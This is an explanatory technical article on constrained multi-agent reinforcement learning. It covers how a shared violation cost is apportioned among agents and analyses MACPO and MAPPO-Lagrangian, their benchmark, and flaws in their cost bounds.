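# Apportioning constraint-violation costs across agents in constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning

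## Limits on a team and limits on its members

In constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to collect reward while keeping some harm, or some use of resources, under a limit. The agents may be robots carrying a load, cars in traffic, or the controllers that run the cooling in a group of buildings. Often the limit applies to the whole group: the robots must not let the load hit a wall, and the buildings must not overload the power line they share. But training adjusts each agent's behaviour separately, so the training algorithm needs a way to correct each agent when the group breaks its limit. Apportioning the cost of a violation means choosing the rule that turns that one violation into a correction for each agent.

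In one example, three buildings, A, B and C, draw electricity from a district line with a cap of 10 kW. Each has a controller that sets its cooling level every hour. The cost for each hour is the number of kilowatts above the cap, or zero if the total is within it. If the buildings draw 5, 4 and 3 kW, the total is 12 kW and the cost is 2. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a similar district of three simulated buildings from CityLearn, a test environment for building energy management.

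### One agent under a budget

At each step, a single agent, such as a building's temperature controller, observes the state s of its surroundings (the temperature, the hour), takes an action a, and receives a reward r(s, a), a number that is higher when things go well. In a building, the reward might be higher when rooms are closer to the temperature the occupants want. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected total reward.

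A designer could subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward, but would then have to guess how heavy to make it. The constrained Markov decision process, the standard model in this field, keeps harm and reward apart. The environment emits a second number at each step, the cost c(s, a), and the designer sets a budget d, the highest expected total cost that the constraint allows:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

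subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many runs, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. At γ = 1 all steps count equally.

The 10 kW cap is part of the cost function and determines which hours have a cost, while the budget limits the total cost. Three hours at 12 kW would use up a daily budget of 6 exactly. In the CityLearn experiments, the budget was 28.76 kWh of excess over 719 steps.

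A budget of this kind also holds only on average, so costs can exceed it on a bad day if other days make up for it. De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*, call such a constraint "soft" and use "hard" for one that must hold whatever happens. In a power grid, a soft limit is suitable where a short overload would only warm the equipment, but the limit should be hard where an overload would cause a blackout.

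The usual way to solve the problem is to put a price on cost. The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier, or simply the multiplier. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the price of violating the constraint. At a fixed price the agent faces an ordinary learning problem with reward r − λc. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

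λ ← max(0, λ + β (J_C(π) − d))

where β is a step size. Suppose the district's expected cost is 9 per day against the budget of 6. With β = 0.05, the multiplier rises from 1 to 1.15. If the controllers then learn to bring the expected cost down to 4, the district has a slack (budget minus expected cost) of 2, and the next update lowers the multiplier to 1.05.

Under suitable mathematical conditions, the best policy with the right multiplier on constraint costs is also the best policy under the constraint. If that multiplier is positive, the policy's cost equals the limit. These results do not cover early training. Kushwaha and colleagues note that an agent may keep breaking the limit while the multiplier is too small, or learn slowly if the multiplier starts too large.

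The multiplier λ affects the policy through the advantage, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) defines as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and V is the expected total reward from s when the policy picks that first action too. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The same formula applied to costs gives a cost advantage, which is positive when an action is expected to incur more cost than the policy's average. A critic, a model that learns alongside the policy, estimates the advantages. In a common version of the update, an action becomes more likely when A_R − λA_C is positive, where A_R is the reward advantage and A_C is the cost advantage. For example, if cooling hard at three in the afternoon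 has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1.5, then at λ = 1.15 the combination is −0.725, and the update makes that action less likely.

### Several agents, one outcome

With several agents, the model becomes a constrained Markov game. All agents act at once, and their joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) moves the environment to its next state. Sometimes the agents form a common-reward team, meaning they all maximise the same reward. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), for instance, pairs a shared reward with a single team cost. In CityLearn, by contrast, each building has its own comfort reward, and Cao and colleagues judge the outcome by the sum of these rewards.

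A central computer could in principle choose all the actions. But if each building has ten power settings, three buildings have 1,000 joint actions and twenty buildings have 10^20. Researchers therefore usually give each agent its own policy, which acts on that agent's own observation o_i, and treat the joint policy as a product:

π(a | o) = π_1(a_1 | o_1) × … × π_n(a_n | o_n)

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the most common way to learn such policies. During training, which often takes place in a simulator, the algorithm may use any available information, including the full state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on what it can observe locally. A critic may read all three buildings' meters because it is no longer needed once training ends, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. A rule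 for dividing a violation among the agents during training can likewise use information that no single agent will observe during execution.

The product form also shows where such a rule enters. To improve agent i's policy, the algorithm multiplies the direction of parameter change that would make i's latest action more likely by a number that rates the outcome, which is the agent's learning signal. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a Lagrangian. Each agent can compute its own part of the gradient from its own policy and the expected penalised return for its own state and action, averaged over what the others do. If the environment emits only a team cost, the designer has to decide what learning signal each agent receives.

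### Collective and distributive constraints

The distinction between a limit on a team and limits on its members already exists in ordinary language. *Plural Quantification* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) defines a predicate as distributive if, as a matter of meaning, it holds of some things exactly when it holds of each one. "Is on the table" is distributive because the apples are on the table exactly when each apple is. "Form a circle" is collective because people can form a circle together without any one of them forming a circle. Similarly, "draw no more than 5 kW each" is a distributive limit, and "draw no more than 10 kW together" is a collective one.

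| | Collective constraint | Distributive constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | one function c(s, a) of the joint action | one function c_i(s, a_i) for each agent, of its own action |
| Condition | J_C(π) ≤ d | J_C^i(π) ≤ d_i for every agent i |
| In the district | total draw above 10 kW, at most 6 per day | each building's draw above its own 5 kW connection, at most 1 per day |

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) states its problem in the collective form. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the algorithms MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses the distributive form and lets each agent have several costs, each with its own limit. Its agents still share one reward, so the kind of constraint does not depend on whether the agents share a reward.

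Under the distributive form, agent i's cost at a given step depends only on the state and i's own action, but the other agents help determine the next state, so i's expected total cost depends on the whole joint policy. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the traffic that builds up can cause hazards soon afterwards. They also mention two cars entering an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other, as a case where agents can be individually safe but dangerous together.

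Some requirements make no sense for a single member. Agorio and colleagues have a few robots patrol a larger number of regions, with a required share of the time for each region. If two regions each need a robot 60 per cent of the time, one robot cannot comply, because it would need 120 per cent of its time. Two robots can. (This is a floor and not a ceiling, but a change of sign turns one into the other.)

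A limit can also be collective when the total cost is just the sum of the agents' individual costs. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, study this case for agents that never affect one another's states. Each agent's contribution is easy to measure, but how much cost one agent may incur still depends on how much the others incur, because the limit applies to the total.

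### What the team cost leaves open

In the hour when the buildings draw 5, 4 and 3 kW, the cost of 2 measures exactly how far the district went over the cap, but it does not identify which building should change. The total would fall to 10 and the cost to zero if A cut 2 kW, if C did, or if each building cut two thirds of a kilowatt. Draws of 8, 2 and 2 kW would also have produced a cost of 2. The draws add up to the total, but the excess does not divide into a separate amount for each building in the same way, because an extra kilowatt adds nothing to the cost if the total stays below the cap and adds 1 if the total is already at or above it.

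Two pieces of information are missing here. One is each agent's influence, or how much its action affected the cost. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots carrying a payload towards an obstacle. One robot needs to push sideways while the other two keep going. The collision cost is a single number for all three, and only the geometry of the scene shows whose push matters most.

The other is sacrifice, or what each agent would lose by giving way. In the district, once the total is well above 10 kW, influence can't determine which building should cut back, because a kilowatt less from any building lowers the cost by the same amount. But a kilowatt is worth more to some buildings than to others. Cao and colleagues found that two of their three buildings were overcooled, so easing the cooling would both save power and improve comfort, while the third already tended to run warm. In principle,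 a common-reward team should share the burden in whichever way leaves the team with the most reward. When agents have rewards of their own, sharing the burden also requires deciding how to weigh one agent's loss against another's.

### The signal, the price and the budget

"Dividing the cost" can mean three operations, and they act on different parts of the problem.

A designer can divide the learning signal. Without division, every building receives the whole cost of 2, which is called a broadcast cost. A rule that divides the cost in proportion to each building's draw would give apportioned costs of about 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50. The rule is cost-conserving because these add up to 2. Zheng and colleagues scale their apportioned costs by the number of agents, so that they average to the team cost instead of adding up to it. Their multiplier still responds to the undivided cost, and the constraint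 on the team is unchanged.

The penalty multiplier λ can also be divided among agents. Cao and colleagues leave the team cost whole and give each agent a responsibility share ρ_i, the fraction of the common penalty that applies to that agent's objective. The shares add up to 1, and agent i receives a penalty of Nλρ_i per unit of team cost, where N is the number of agents. With λ = 1 and shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, building A's penalty is 1.5 per unit and the others' is 0.75 each. Equal shares give every building the ordinary penalty of 1. Within a single hour, this is arithmetically the same as splitting the cost signal with the same weights. Over a whole episode the methods differ, because Cao and colleagues apply the same shares in every state, whereas Zheng and colleagues compute new weights at each step. The limit on the team is again unchanged.

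Dividing the budget changes the problem by replacing J_C(π) ≤ d with a separate limit for each agent. De Nijs and colleagues call this preallocation when it happens before the agents act. It is attractive because each agent can then plan without keeping track of the others. In the district, the designer would have to divide both the cap and the budget, for example into caps of 4, 3 and 3 kW and a budget of 2 per day for each building. If the buildings then draw 5, 3 and 2 kW for ten hours, the total never passes 10 kW and the team cost is zero, but building A incurs a cost of 10 against its budget of 2. The separate limits therefore forbid a policy that the collective constraint permits.

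When the cost is a plain sum, such as total energy used, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues rewrite the Lagrangian as a sum over agents, in which each agent's term contains λ(d/N − J_C^i). The limit still applies only to the total cost, through a single multiplier λ, although d/N can look like a separate limit for each agent. With d = 6 and three agents, d/N is 2, but individual costs of 4, 1 and 1 are within the limit. For a given λ, λd/N is a constant that no policy can affect, so it drops out of every agent's gradient.

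## How MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian charge costs to agents

Gu and colleagues proposed MACPO (Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation) and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 2021 for teams with distributive constraints. *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues, 2023) presented both algorithms again in *Artificial Intelligence* and added a third set of test tasks. The algorithms share the same theory but enforce the limits differently. MACPO solves a small constrained problem for each agent, while MAPPO-Lagrangian penalises cost using Lagrange multipliers. Neither has a rule for dividing a team violation, because the theory assumes that the environment reports a separate cost for each agent.

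### Separate costs, shared reward

The theory uses the distributive form, with a cost c_i(s, a_i) and a budget d_i for each agent and one reward r(s, a) for the whole team. (One cost per agent is enough to show how the algorithms work.)

In the three-building district, a limit on each building's own connection fits this form, and nobody has to work out who caused an excess. A limit on the shared line does not fit, because the excess there depends on all three buildings' draws. To run either algorithm on the shared line, a designer must first choose what to use as c_i, such as a share of the cost for each agent or the full cost for every agent.

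Researchers usually assumed that agents had separate costs. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) observed that each agent typically has its own constraint in the multi-agent literature, and Zheng and colleagues made a similar observation in 2026.

The difference between reward and cost carries over to the critics. One shared critic estimates the reward advantage A_R(s, a) of the joint action. Each agent also has its own cost critic, which predicts that agent's future costs and gives it a cost advantage:

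A_C^i(s, a_i) = Q_C^i(s, a_i) − V_C^i(s)

Q_C^i is agent i's expected total cost after it takes action a_i, averaged over what the other agents do under their current policies. The other agents' choices are therefore part of agent i's environment.

### Taking turns on the reward

Both algorithms update the agents one at a time, in a new random order at each iteration. Gu and colleagues took this scheme from HATRPO, an earlier method without constraints. It rests on an identity that splits the joint reward advantage into one term per agent:

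A_R(s, a) = A_R^1(s, a_1) + A_R^2(s, a_1, a_2) + … + A_R^n(s, a_1, …, a_n)

Each term is the change in expected reward when one more agent's action becomes known, averaged over the actions of the agents later in the order. Suppose two robots can lift a table, and lifting together is worth 5 more than their average behaviour. Robot 1's decision to lift may account for only 1 of that 5, because robot 2 might not help. Once robot 1 is lifting, robot 2's decision to lift accounts for the other 4. The terms add up to 5 whichever robot comes first, and this holds for any form of reward.

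Each agent in turn looks for the policy with the highest score. The score is the agent's surrogate return minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new policy differs from the old one. The surrogate return is the agent's term of the identity, averaged over the states that the old policies visited and over the new policies of the agents that have already updated. Keeping the old policy scores zero, so the best choice scores at least zero. The sum of these scores is a lower bound on the change in the team's expected reward, so the expected reward cannot fall.

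### The bound on each agent's cost

For costs, Gu and colleagues use a bound that involves only one agent's surrogate:

J_C^i(π̄) ≤ J_C^i(π) + L_C^i(π̄_i) + ν_i Σ_h D_KL^max(π_h, π̄_h)

Here π is the old joint policy and π̄ the new one. The surrogate L_C^i is agent i's average cost advantage when it follows its new policy in the states the old policies visited. D_KL^max is the largest KL divergence in any state, and the sum runs over all agents. The factor ν_i equals 4γ max|A_C^i| / (1 − γ)².

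The cost surrogate L_C^i contains no other agent's new policy, whereas the reward surrogate includes the new policies of all the agents that updated earlier. Gu and colleagues stress that if all the policies change little enough, each agent can control its own cost by looking at its own cost surrogate.

The proof first treats the whole team as a single learner and applies a bound that John Schulman and colleagues derived for that case in 2015. Under this bound, agent i's cost can rise by at most its average cost advantage under the new joint policy, plus a term for the distance between the old and new joint policies. Because the agents have separate costs, the proof then writes agent i's cost advantage as a function of a_i alone, so the average over the new joint policy becomes an average over agent i's new policy. Finally, it splits the distance term into one term per agent, because the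 joint policy is the product of the agents' individual policies.

The second step needs more than separate costs, because agent i's later costs depend on the next state s', which every agent influences. The full cost advantage is

A_C^i(s, a) = c_i(s, a_i) + γ E[V_C^i(s') | s, a] − V_C^i(s)

and it depends on the whole joint action through the middle term. Writing A_C^i(s, a_i) in its place averages the other agents' actions over their old policies, although those agents are changing their policies too. Only the distance term remains to cover the effect of their changes on agent i.

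That term can be too small. Suppose robot 1 rides on a cart that robot 2 drives, and robot 1 incurs a cost of 1 for every step the cart spends in a hot zone. Robot 1 cannot affect the cart, so all of robot 1's actions have zero cost advantage. L_C^1 and ν_1 are then both zero, and the bound reduces to J_C^1(π̄) ≤ J_C^1(π), which means robot 1's expected cost cannot rise. But robot 2 can raise that cost by driving into the hot zone more often, so the printed inequality is false in this case.

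Even with a positive ν_i, another agent's effect on agent i's cost can exceed the KL term meant to cover it if that agent's policy change is small enough. Halving the policy change roughly halves the effect but reduces the KL term to about a quarter. Gu and colleagues' example of the car that runs a red light is one such case.

The bound does hold if the other agents don't influence agent i's future costs, as in the setting of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, where agents never affect one another's states. A possible repair for other settings is to apply the identity for the reward advantage to costs, where it also holds. This would split the change in robot 1's cost into a term for each robot, and robot 2 would have to check its new policy against robot 1's cost limit as well as its own. With n agents and one cost each, every agent would have to check n limits instead of one.

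Aydeniz and colleagues rewrote the bound for a team cost c(s, a). Their surrogate also uses one agent's new policy and the others' old policies, so their version has the same gap. With a team cost, the other agents' actions also affect the cost at the current step, not only at later steps.

### What the guarantee covers

Gu and colleagues state their guarantee for an idealised algorithm that can evaluate every policy in every state. According to their theorem, the team's expected reward never falls from one iteration to the next, and every agent's expected cost stays within its budget throughout.

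To protect the other agents' budgets, the idealised algorithm also limits how far each agent may move. The limit is the smallest value obtained by dividing each other agent's remaining slack by that agent's ν. In the cart example ν_1 is zero, so robot 1's slack places no limit on robot 2. The cost half of the theorem therefore needs an extra condition on how agents affect one another's later costs. The reward argument does not have this problem because its surrogates use the joint advantage.

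The theorem also requires every agent to start within its budget. If an agent is already over budget, its slack is negative and there may be no permitted step. The guarantee, like the budgets, holds only on average.

The idealised algorithm is impractical on a robot because it would have to find the largest KL divergence over all states. Its steps would also be extremely small, because the penalty factor is 39,600 times the largest advantage at γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both approximate the algorithm with neural networks.

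### MACPO step by step

One iteration of MACPO runs as follows.

1. The agents act under their current policies and record the results. The critics turn the record into a reward advantage for the team and a cost advantage for each agent.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in random order.
3. The first agent computes two gradients with respect to its own policy parameters: g, the direction in which its reward surrogate rises fastest, and b, the same for its own cost surrogate.
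4. The agent solves a simplified problem for x, the change in its parameters. It then shortens the step, if necessary, until the recorded data show a better reward and an acceptable cost.
5. If no such step exists, the agent takes a recovery step, which lowers its cost without regard to reward.
6. The algorithm adjusts the reward advantages for this agent's new policy, and the next agent takes its turn.

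The simplified problem in step 4 is

maximise g·x

subject to (J_C^i − d_i) + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

The first condition is the linearised cost constraint. The predicted change in cost, b·x, plus the amount by which the agent currently exceeds its budget, must not be positive. The second condition defines the trust region, the neighbourhood in which the approximations are reasonable. The matrix H describes how quickly the average KL divergence grows as the parameters change.

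A two-parameter policy shows how the two conditions interact. Let g = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0), so that both parameters raise reward but only the first raises cost, and let the trust region allow any step of length up to 0.2. Without a cost constraint, the best step is (0.14, 0.14). If the agent has a slack of 0.1, the first parameter can rise by at most 0.1, and the best step becomes (0.10, 0.17). If the agent is 0.1 over budget, the first parameter must fall by 0.1, and the best step is (−0.10, 0.17). If it is 0.3 over budget, no allowed step can bring it back within the limit, so it takes the recovery step (−0.2, 0) and forgoes any reward gain for that turn.

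MACPO also has a multiplier, v, which weights cost in the update direction H⁻¹(g − vb). In the example, v is about 0.42 when the agent is 0.1 under budget and about 1.58 when it is 0.1 over. Zheng and colleagues point out that MACPO solves for v afresh at every agent's update, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian method carries its multiplier from one iteration to the next.

These rules charge a violation to the agent whose cost function records it. The robot on the cart has a b of zero, or close to zero with sampling noise. If its cost exceeds the limit, it will keep taking recovery steps that sacrifice reward and barely reduce the cost. The driver could reduce that cost, but its own cost constraint doesn't require it to.

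Step 6 applies only to the reward. If an agent's update raises an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the algorithm multiplies the recorded reward advantage by 1.5 before the next agent uses it. The cost advantages keep their values from before any agent updated its policy, so several agents that share one cost can each use up the same slack.

The neural-network version differs from the theory in several ways. It limits the average KL divergence instead of the maximum, replaces the surrogates with linear approximations, and estimates everything from samples. The theory also lets every policy depend on the full state, whereas in the implementation each agent acts on its own observation. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a step can produce an infeasible policy, but argue that recovery is easy because the steps are small. In *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*,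 Zhao, Yang and colleagues object that the approximations often lead to infeasible updates and that the recovery steps then waste samples.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian step by step

MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids the matrix H, whose size grows with the square of the number of policy parameters. It builds on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and adds a Lagrange multiplier for each agent's cost. Its data collection, critics, random order and adjustment of the reward advantages are the same as in MACPO.

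When agent i's turn comes, the algorithm combines the two advantages into one number for each recorded step:

M_i = A_R − λ_i A_C^i

where A_R already includes the adjustment for the agents that moved earlier. As with a single agent, the update makes an action more likely when this number is positive. A clipped objective keeps these changes small. It uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and limits the benefit of moving this ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If M_i is positive and the ratio has already reached 1.2, for instance, a further increase earns the agent nothing.

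Each agent has its own multiplier, so agents on the same team can weigh costs differently. Suppose two agents both have a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1.5. If the first is over its cost limit and has a multiplier of 1, its combined advantage is −0.5, and it learns to avoid the action. If the second is within its limit and has a multiplier of 0, its combined advantage is 1, and it learns to repeat the action, no matter how far the first agent is over its limit. Aydeniz and colleagues compare this design with a single multiplier for a team cost. They argue that individual cost critics that use local information scale better as the team grows, while a joint critic uses more information and usually makes better estimates.

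After each change to the policy, the algorithm also corrects the multiplier:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + α [(1 − γ)(J_C^i − d_i) + S_i])

S_i is the sum of agent i's cost advantages over an episode, weighted by the probability ratios and averaged over the recorded episodes. The ratios adjust for the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data. In the experiments, α was 0.001, and each agent updated its policy and multiplier five times per turn.

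Gu and colleagues give two different starting values for λ_i. Their pseudocode sets it to zero at the beginning of every agent's turn, but their list of settings includes a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78, and they don't explain how the two fit together. The starting value matters because the multiplier changes so slowly. In the MuJoCo tasks described below, the cost is at most 1 per step, so the discounted total cannot exceed 100 and the first term in the square brackets cannot exceed 1. Over five rounds, that term adds at most 0.005 to the multiplier. S_i can be larger, but it can have either sign. Cost has a substantial weight from the first round if λ_i starts at 0.78, but may have almost none if it starts at zero.

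The pseudocode adds to the uncertainty by computing M_i before the five rounds, when λ_i is still zero. If the program computed M_i only there, cost would never affect the policy, so a working version must either recompute M_i as λ_i changes or start λ_i at a positive value. Zheng and colleagues, who reran both algorithms in 2026, describe their version of MAPPO-Lagrangian as resetting the multipliers for each agent.

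Resetting the multiplier also discards information from earlier iterations about how large it should be. Without resets, a persistent violation keeps raising the multiplier until the agent responds. After a reset, the multiplier depends on its starting value and five small corrections. Even with a better schedule, clipping and a limited number of updates cannot ensure that the policy meets the limit at every iteration, as Zheng and colleagues note.

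### The benchmark: one body, several agents

To test the algorithms, Gu and colleagues created Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each agent controls part of a single robot. In the task Ant 2x4, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot. In HalfCheetah 6x1, six agents each control one joint of a two-legged runner.

The robots have to move forward without coming too close to obstacles. For the Ant tasks, which take place in a corridor, the cost after each step is

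c = 0 if 0.2 ≤ z ≤ 1.0 and |x − x_wall| ≥ 1.8

c = 1 otherwise

where z is the height of the robot's torso and x its position relative to the wall, both in metres. The robot incurs a cost when it topples over or comes within 1.8 m of a wall. In the HalfCheetah tasks, bombs move along the corridor, and the cost is 1 whenever the torso is less than 9 m from one.

These formulas have no agent index and no term for any agent's own action. Gu and colleagues' public code repository describes the environment as emitting a cost of 1 "for an agent" when the robot gets too close to a wall. This condition concerns the torso, so all agents that receive a cost under it must receive the same one, though the wording might suggest separate costs. The example code for *Safe Multi Agent Robosuite*, a companion benchmark with robot arms, likewise returns a single cost for the joint action.

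The published settings also list only one budget for each task. If every agent has the same cost and budget, the separate limits J_C^i ≤ d_i are all the same inequality. The benchmark in effect imposes a collective constraint with a broadcast cost, although the theory describes a distributive constraint.

A cost that depends only on the state can still satisfy the formal definition, as a function c_i(s, a_i) that ignores a_i. Agents then influence the cost only through later states, and the cost bound omits the other agents' influence through those states. For example, when one leg pushes the torso towards the wall, every other leg's cost rises as well.

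The shared cost also makes each agent's learning signal noisier. Agent i's cost advantage is defined as an average over the other agents' actions, but the algorithm estimates it for a single recorded step by comparing the costs that followed with the critic's prediction. If the left legs push the robot towards the wall while the right legs try to hold it back, the algorithm records the same rise in cost for both groups. It can detect that the right legs' action was helpful only from many recorded steps with different combinations of actions.

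### The original experiments

Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three methods that have no cost constraint: IPPO, in which each agent learns independently; MAPPO; and HAPPO, which updates the agents in sequence, as the two new algorithms do. They ran every method with five random seeds. The nine main tasks used three robots, each with its body divided among agents in three different ways. In a further test, agents used two robot arms to insert a peg into a hole.

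| Task | Cost of 1 at a step when | Budget listed for MACPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (2x4, 4x2, 2x4d) | torso within 1.8 m of a wall, or robot topples | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant (2x3, 3x2, 6x1) | same, in a 9 m corridor | 1 |
| HalfCheetah (2x3, 3x2, 6x1) | torso within 9 m of a bomb | 5 |
| TwoArmPegInHole | peg enters the unsafe area | 30 |

Both algorithms began with unsafe policies, so the theorem did not cover the start of training. In the learning curves, their costs fell quickly and then stayed near zero on the walking and peg tasks, while the three unconstrained methods continued to violate the limits by large amounts. MACPO's cost fell more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. MAPPO-Lagrangian was less exact early in training, which Gu and colleagues attribute to its five update rounds. These may be too few to solve the constrained problem at that stage, and they suggest using more.

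MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it outperformed the unconstrained MAPPO. This gain could come from the update scheme, since MAPPO-Lagrangian updates its agents in sequence and MAPPO does not. The constraint may also have helped, because falls count as a cost on these tasks and avoiding them may help a robot to walk. No method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task, but HAPPO was unsafe.

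The experiments are good evidence that the two algorithms can reduce a robot's cost, since none of the three baselines uses the cost. But they don't show how to divide a cost among agents, because no method in the comparison gives agents different shares.

A harder version of ManyAgent Ant had a corridor 12 m wide with walls that fold at 30 degrees, and a cost limit of 10. In the paper, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian were the only methods that learned to respect this limit. The code repository of Gu and colleagues labels a demonstration video of MAPPO-Lagrangian on this task as unsafe and one of MACPO as safe, while the project page for *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control* labels videos of both algorithms as safe. The limit applies to the average cost, so a single run can exceed it without contradicting the paper's results.

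## How agents use up a shared budget within one update

MACPO gives each agent its own slack. When agents have separate costs, the slack one agent uses at the current step doesn't reduce another agent's budget. In the walking benchmark, however, all the agents receive the same cost under the same budget, so they all measure the same slack and each may use all of it.

### Four agents and a budget of 50

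Suppose four agents share a team cost with a budget of 50, and the current expected cost is 40. MACPO's linearised constraint lets agent i take any step x_i that satisfies

(40 − 50) + b_i·x_i ≤ 0

where b_i·x_i is the predicted change in the team cost if only agent i moves. Each agent may therefore add 10. If a higher cost would also bring more reward, each agent will add the full 10. To first order (that is, if the policy changes are small enough for their effects simply to add up), the cost rises to 40 + 4 × 10 = 80. All four agents have met their own version of the constraint, and the team is 30 over budget.

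Now suppose the cost starts at 60. Each agent has to remove the whole excess of 10, and the cost falls to 60 − 4 × 10 = 20. The team is 30 under budget and has given up reward for a reduction it didn't need.

Updating the agents in sequence does not prevent this, because MACPO doesn't refresh the cost advantages between turns. The check that shortens a step uses those same advantages, so it cannot account for how much of the budget earlier agents have used.

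If each of n agents corrects the whole gap between cost and budget, together they correct it n times over, which multiplies the gap by −(n − 1). With a budget of 50 and a starting cost of 40, two agents would make the cost alternate between 40 and 60 indefinitely. Four agents would move it from 40 to 80 and then to −40. The cost can't be negative, so the linear prediction is no longer accurate by that point.

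The original experiments were a weak test of this problem. Both algorithms kept costs near zero on tasks with budgets as high as 5 and 30, so the agents left most of the budget unused. Budget violations appear when pursuing reward brings the team's costs close to the limit.

### How far a small trust region helps

The trust region limits how much any one agent can change the cost. Under the condition ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ, the largest predicted change is

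m = √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b)

which is also the amount that a full recovery step removes. If m is 3 for each of the four agents, the cost can rise from 40 only to 52, and it can fall from 60 only to 48. The error is now 2 in each direction instead of 30.

The overshoot is largest when the slack equals m. From a cost of 47, each agent can add 3, and the cost reaches 59. In general, the overshoot is at most (n − 1)m, to first order. To keep this bound constant as the team grows, m has to shrink in proportion to 1/(n − 1). Since m depends on the square root of δ, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/(n − 1)², and a large team would then learn very slowly.

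The idealised algorithm behind MACPO has some further protection because it recalculates each agent's trust region from the slack that the other agents have left. If the first agent uses all the slack, the next one gets a region of size zero and can't move. But if the first agent stops just short of the limit, the second gets a very small region in which it can still add more cost than the remaining slack, since the KL divergence shrinks faster than the change in cost as the policy step gets smaller. MACPO itself uses a fixed δ, so it lacks this protection.

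### The bound for a joint cost

The correct bound comes from applying to the team cost the same identity that MACPO applies to the reward. Let A_C(s, a) be the cost advantage of the joint action. Schulman's bound, with the whole team as a single learner, is

J_C(π̄) ≤ J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] + ν D_KL^max(π, π̄)

where the average is over states that the old policies visit and actions that all the new policies choose. The identity splits A_C(s, a) into one term per agent, and the h-th term depends on the actions of agents 1 to h. Let L_C^h be the average of that term when agents 1 to h all follow their new policies. This is agent h's sequential cost surrogate. The KL divergence of the joint policy is at most the sum of the agents' own maximum divergences, so

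J_C(π̄) ≤ J_C(π) + Σ_h L_C^h + ν Σ_h D_KL^max(π_h, π̄_h)

Gu and colleagues use the corresponding lower bound on reward to prove that the reward never falls. For cost, this inequality means that the sum of all the agents' surrogates, plus the KL term, must fit within the slack.

For small steps, L_C^h is approximately b_h·x_h, and the linearised constraint becomes

(J_C − d) + Σ_h b_h·x_h ≤ 0

This is one condition on the agents' combined step, whereas MACPO on a shared cost imposes n separate conditions. In the example, the four changes together may add at most 10.

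A smaller case shows why the surrogates have to be sequential when steps are larger. Two robots each decide once whether to enter a marked zone, and the team cost is 1 if at least one of them does. Each enters with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Both then raise their probability to 0.5, which raises the expected cost to 0.75. Robot 1's surrogate is 0.36, because its change alone would raise the expected cost to 0.55. Given that change, robot 2's surrogate is 0.20, and the two surrogates add up to the whole increase of 0.56. If both surrogates used the other robot's old policy, they would add up to 0.72, because they would double-count some of the cases in which both robots enter. If the robots only moved from 0.1 to 0.11, the two separate surrogates would add up to 0.018, very close to the true increase of 0.0179.

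### A published bound that counts only one agent

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints*, state a different bound for a team cost. In the notation used here, their lemma is

J_C(π̄) ≤ J_C(π) + L_C(π̄_i) + ν Σ_h D_KL^max(π_h, π̄_h)

for any agent i, with ν = 4γ max|A_C| / (1 − γ)². The surrogate L_C(π̄_i) is the average joint cost advantage when agent i follows its new policy and everyone else follows their old one. The KL term covers all the agents, but the surrogate covers only one. If the lemma were true, each agent could safely check its own surrogate against the full slack, as the four agents did above.

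The lemma can fail in the two-robot example when the discount factor γ is zero, which the paper's definitions allow. In that case, ν is also zero and the KL term disappears. If robot 2 raises its probability of entering from 0.1 to 0.5 while robot 1 changes nothing, the expected cost rises from 0.19 to 0.55. Robot 1's surrogate is zero, so the lemma with i = 1 gives 0.55 ≤ 0.19, which is false.

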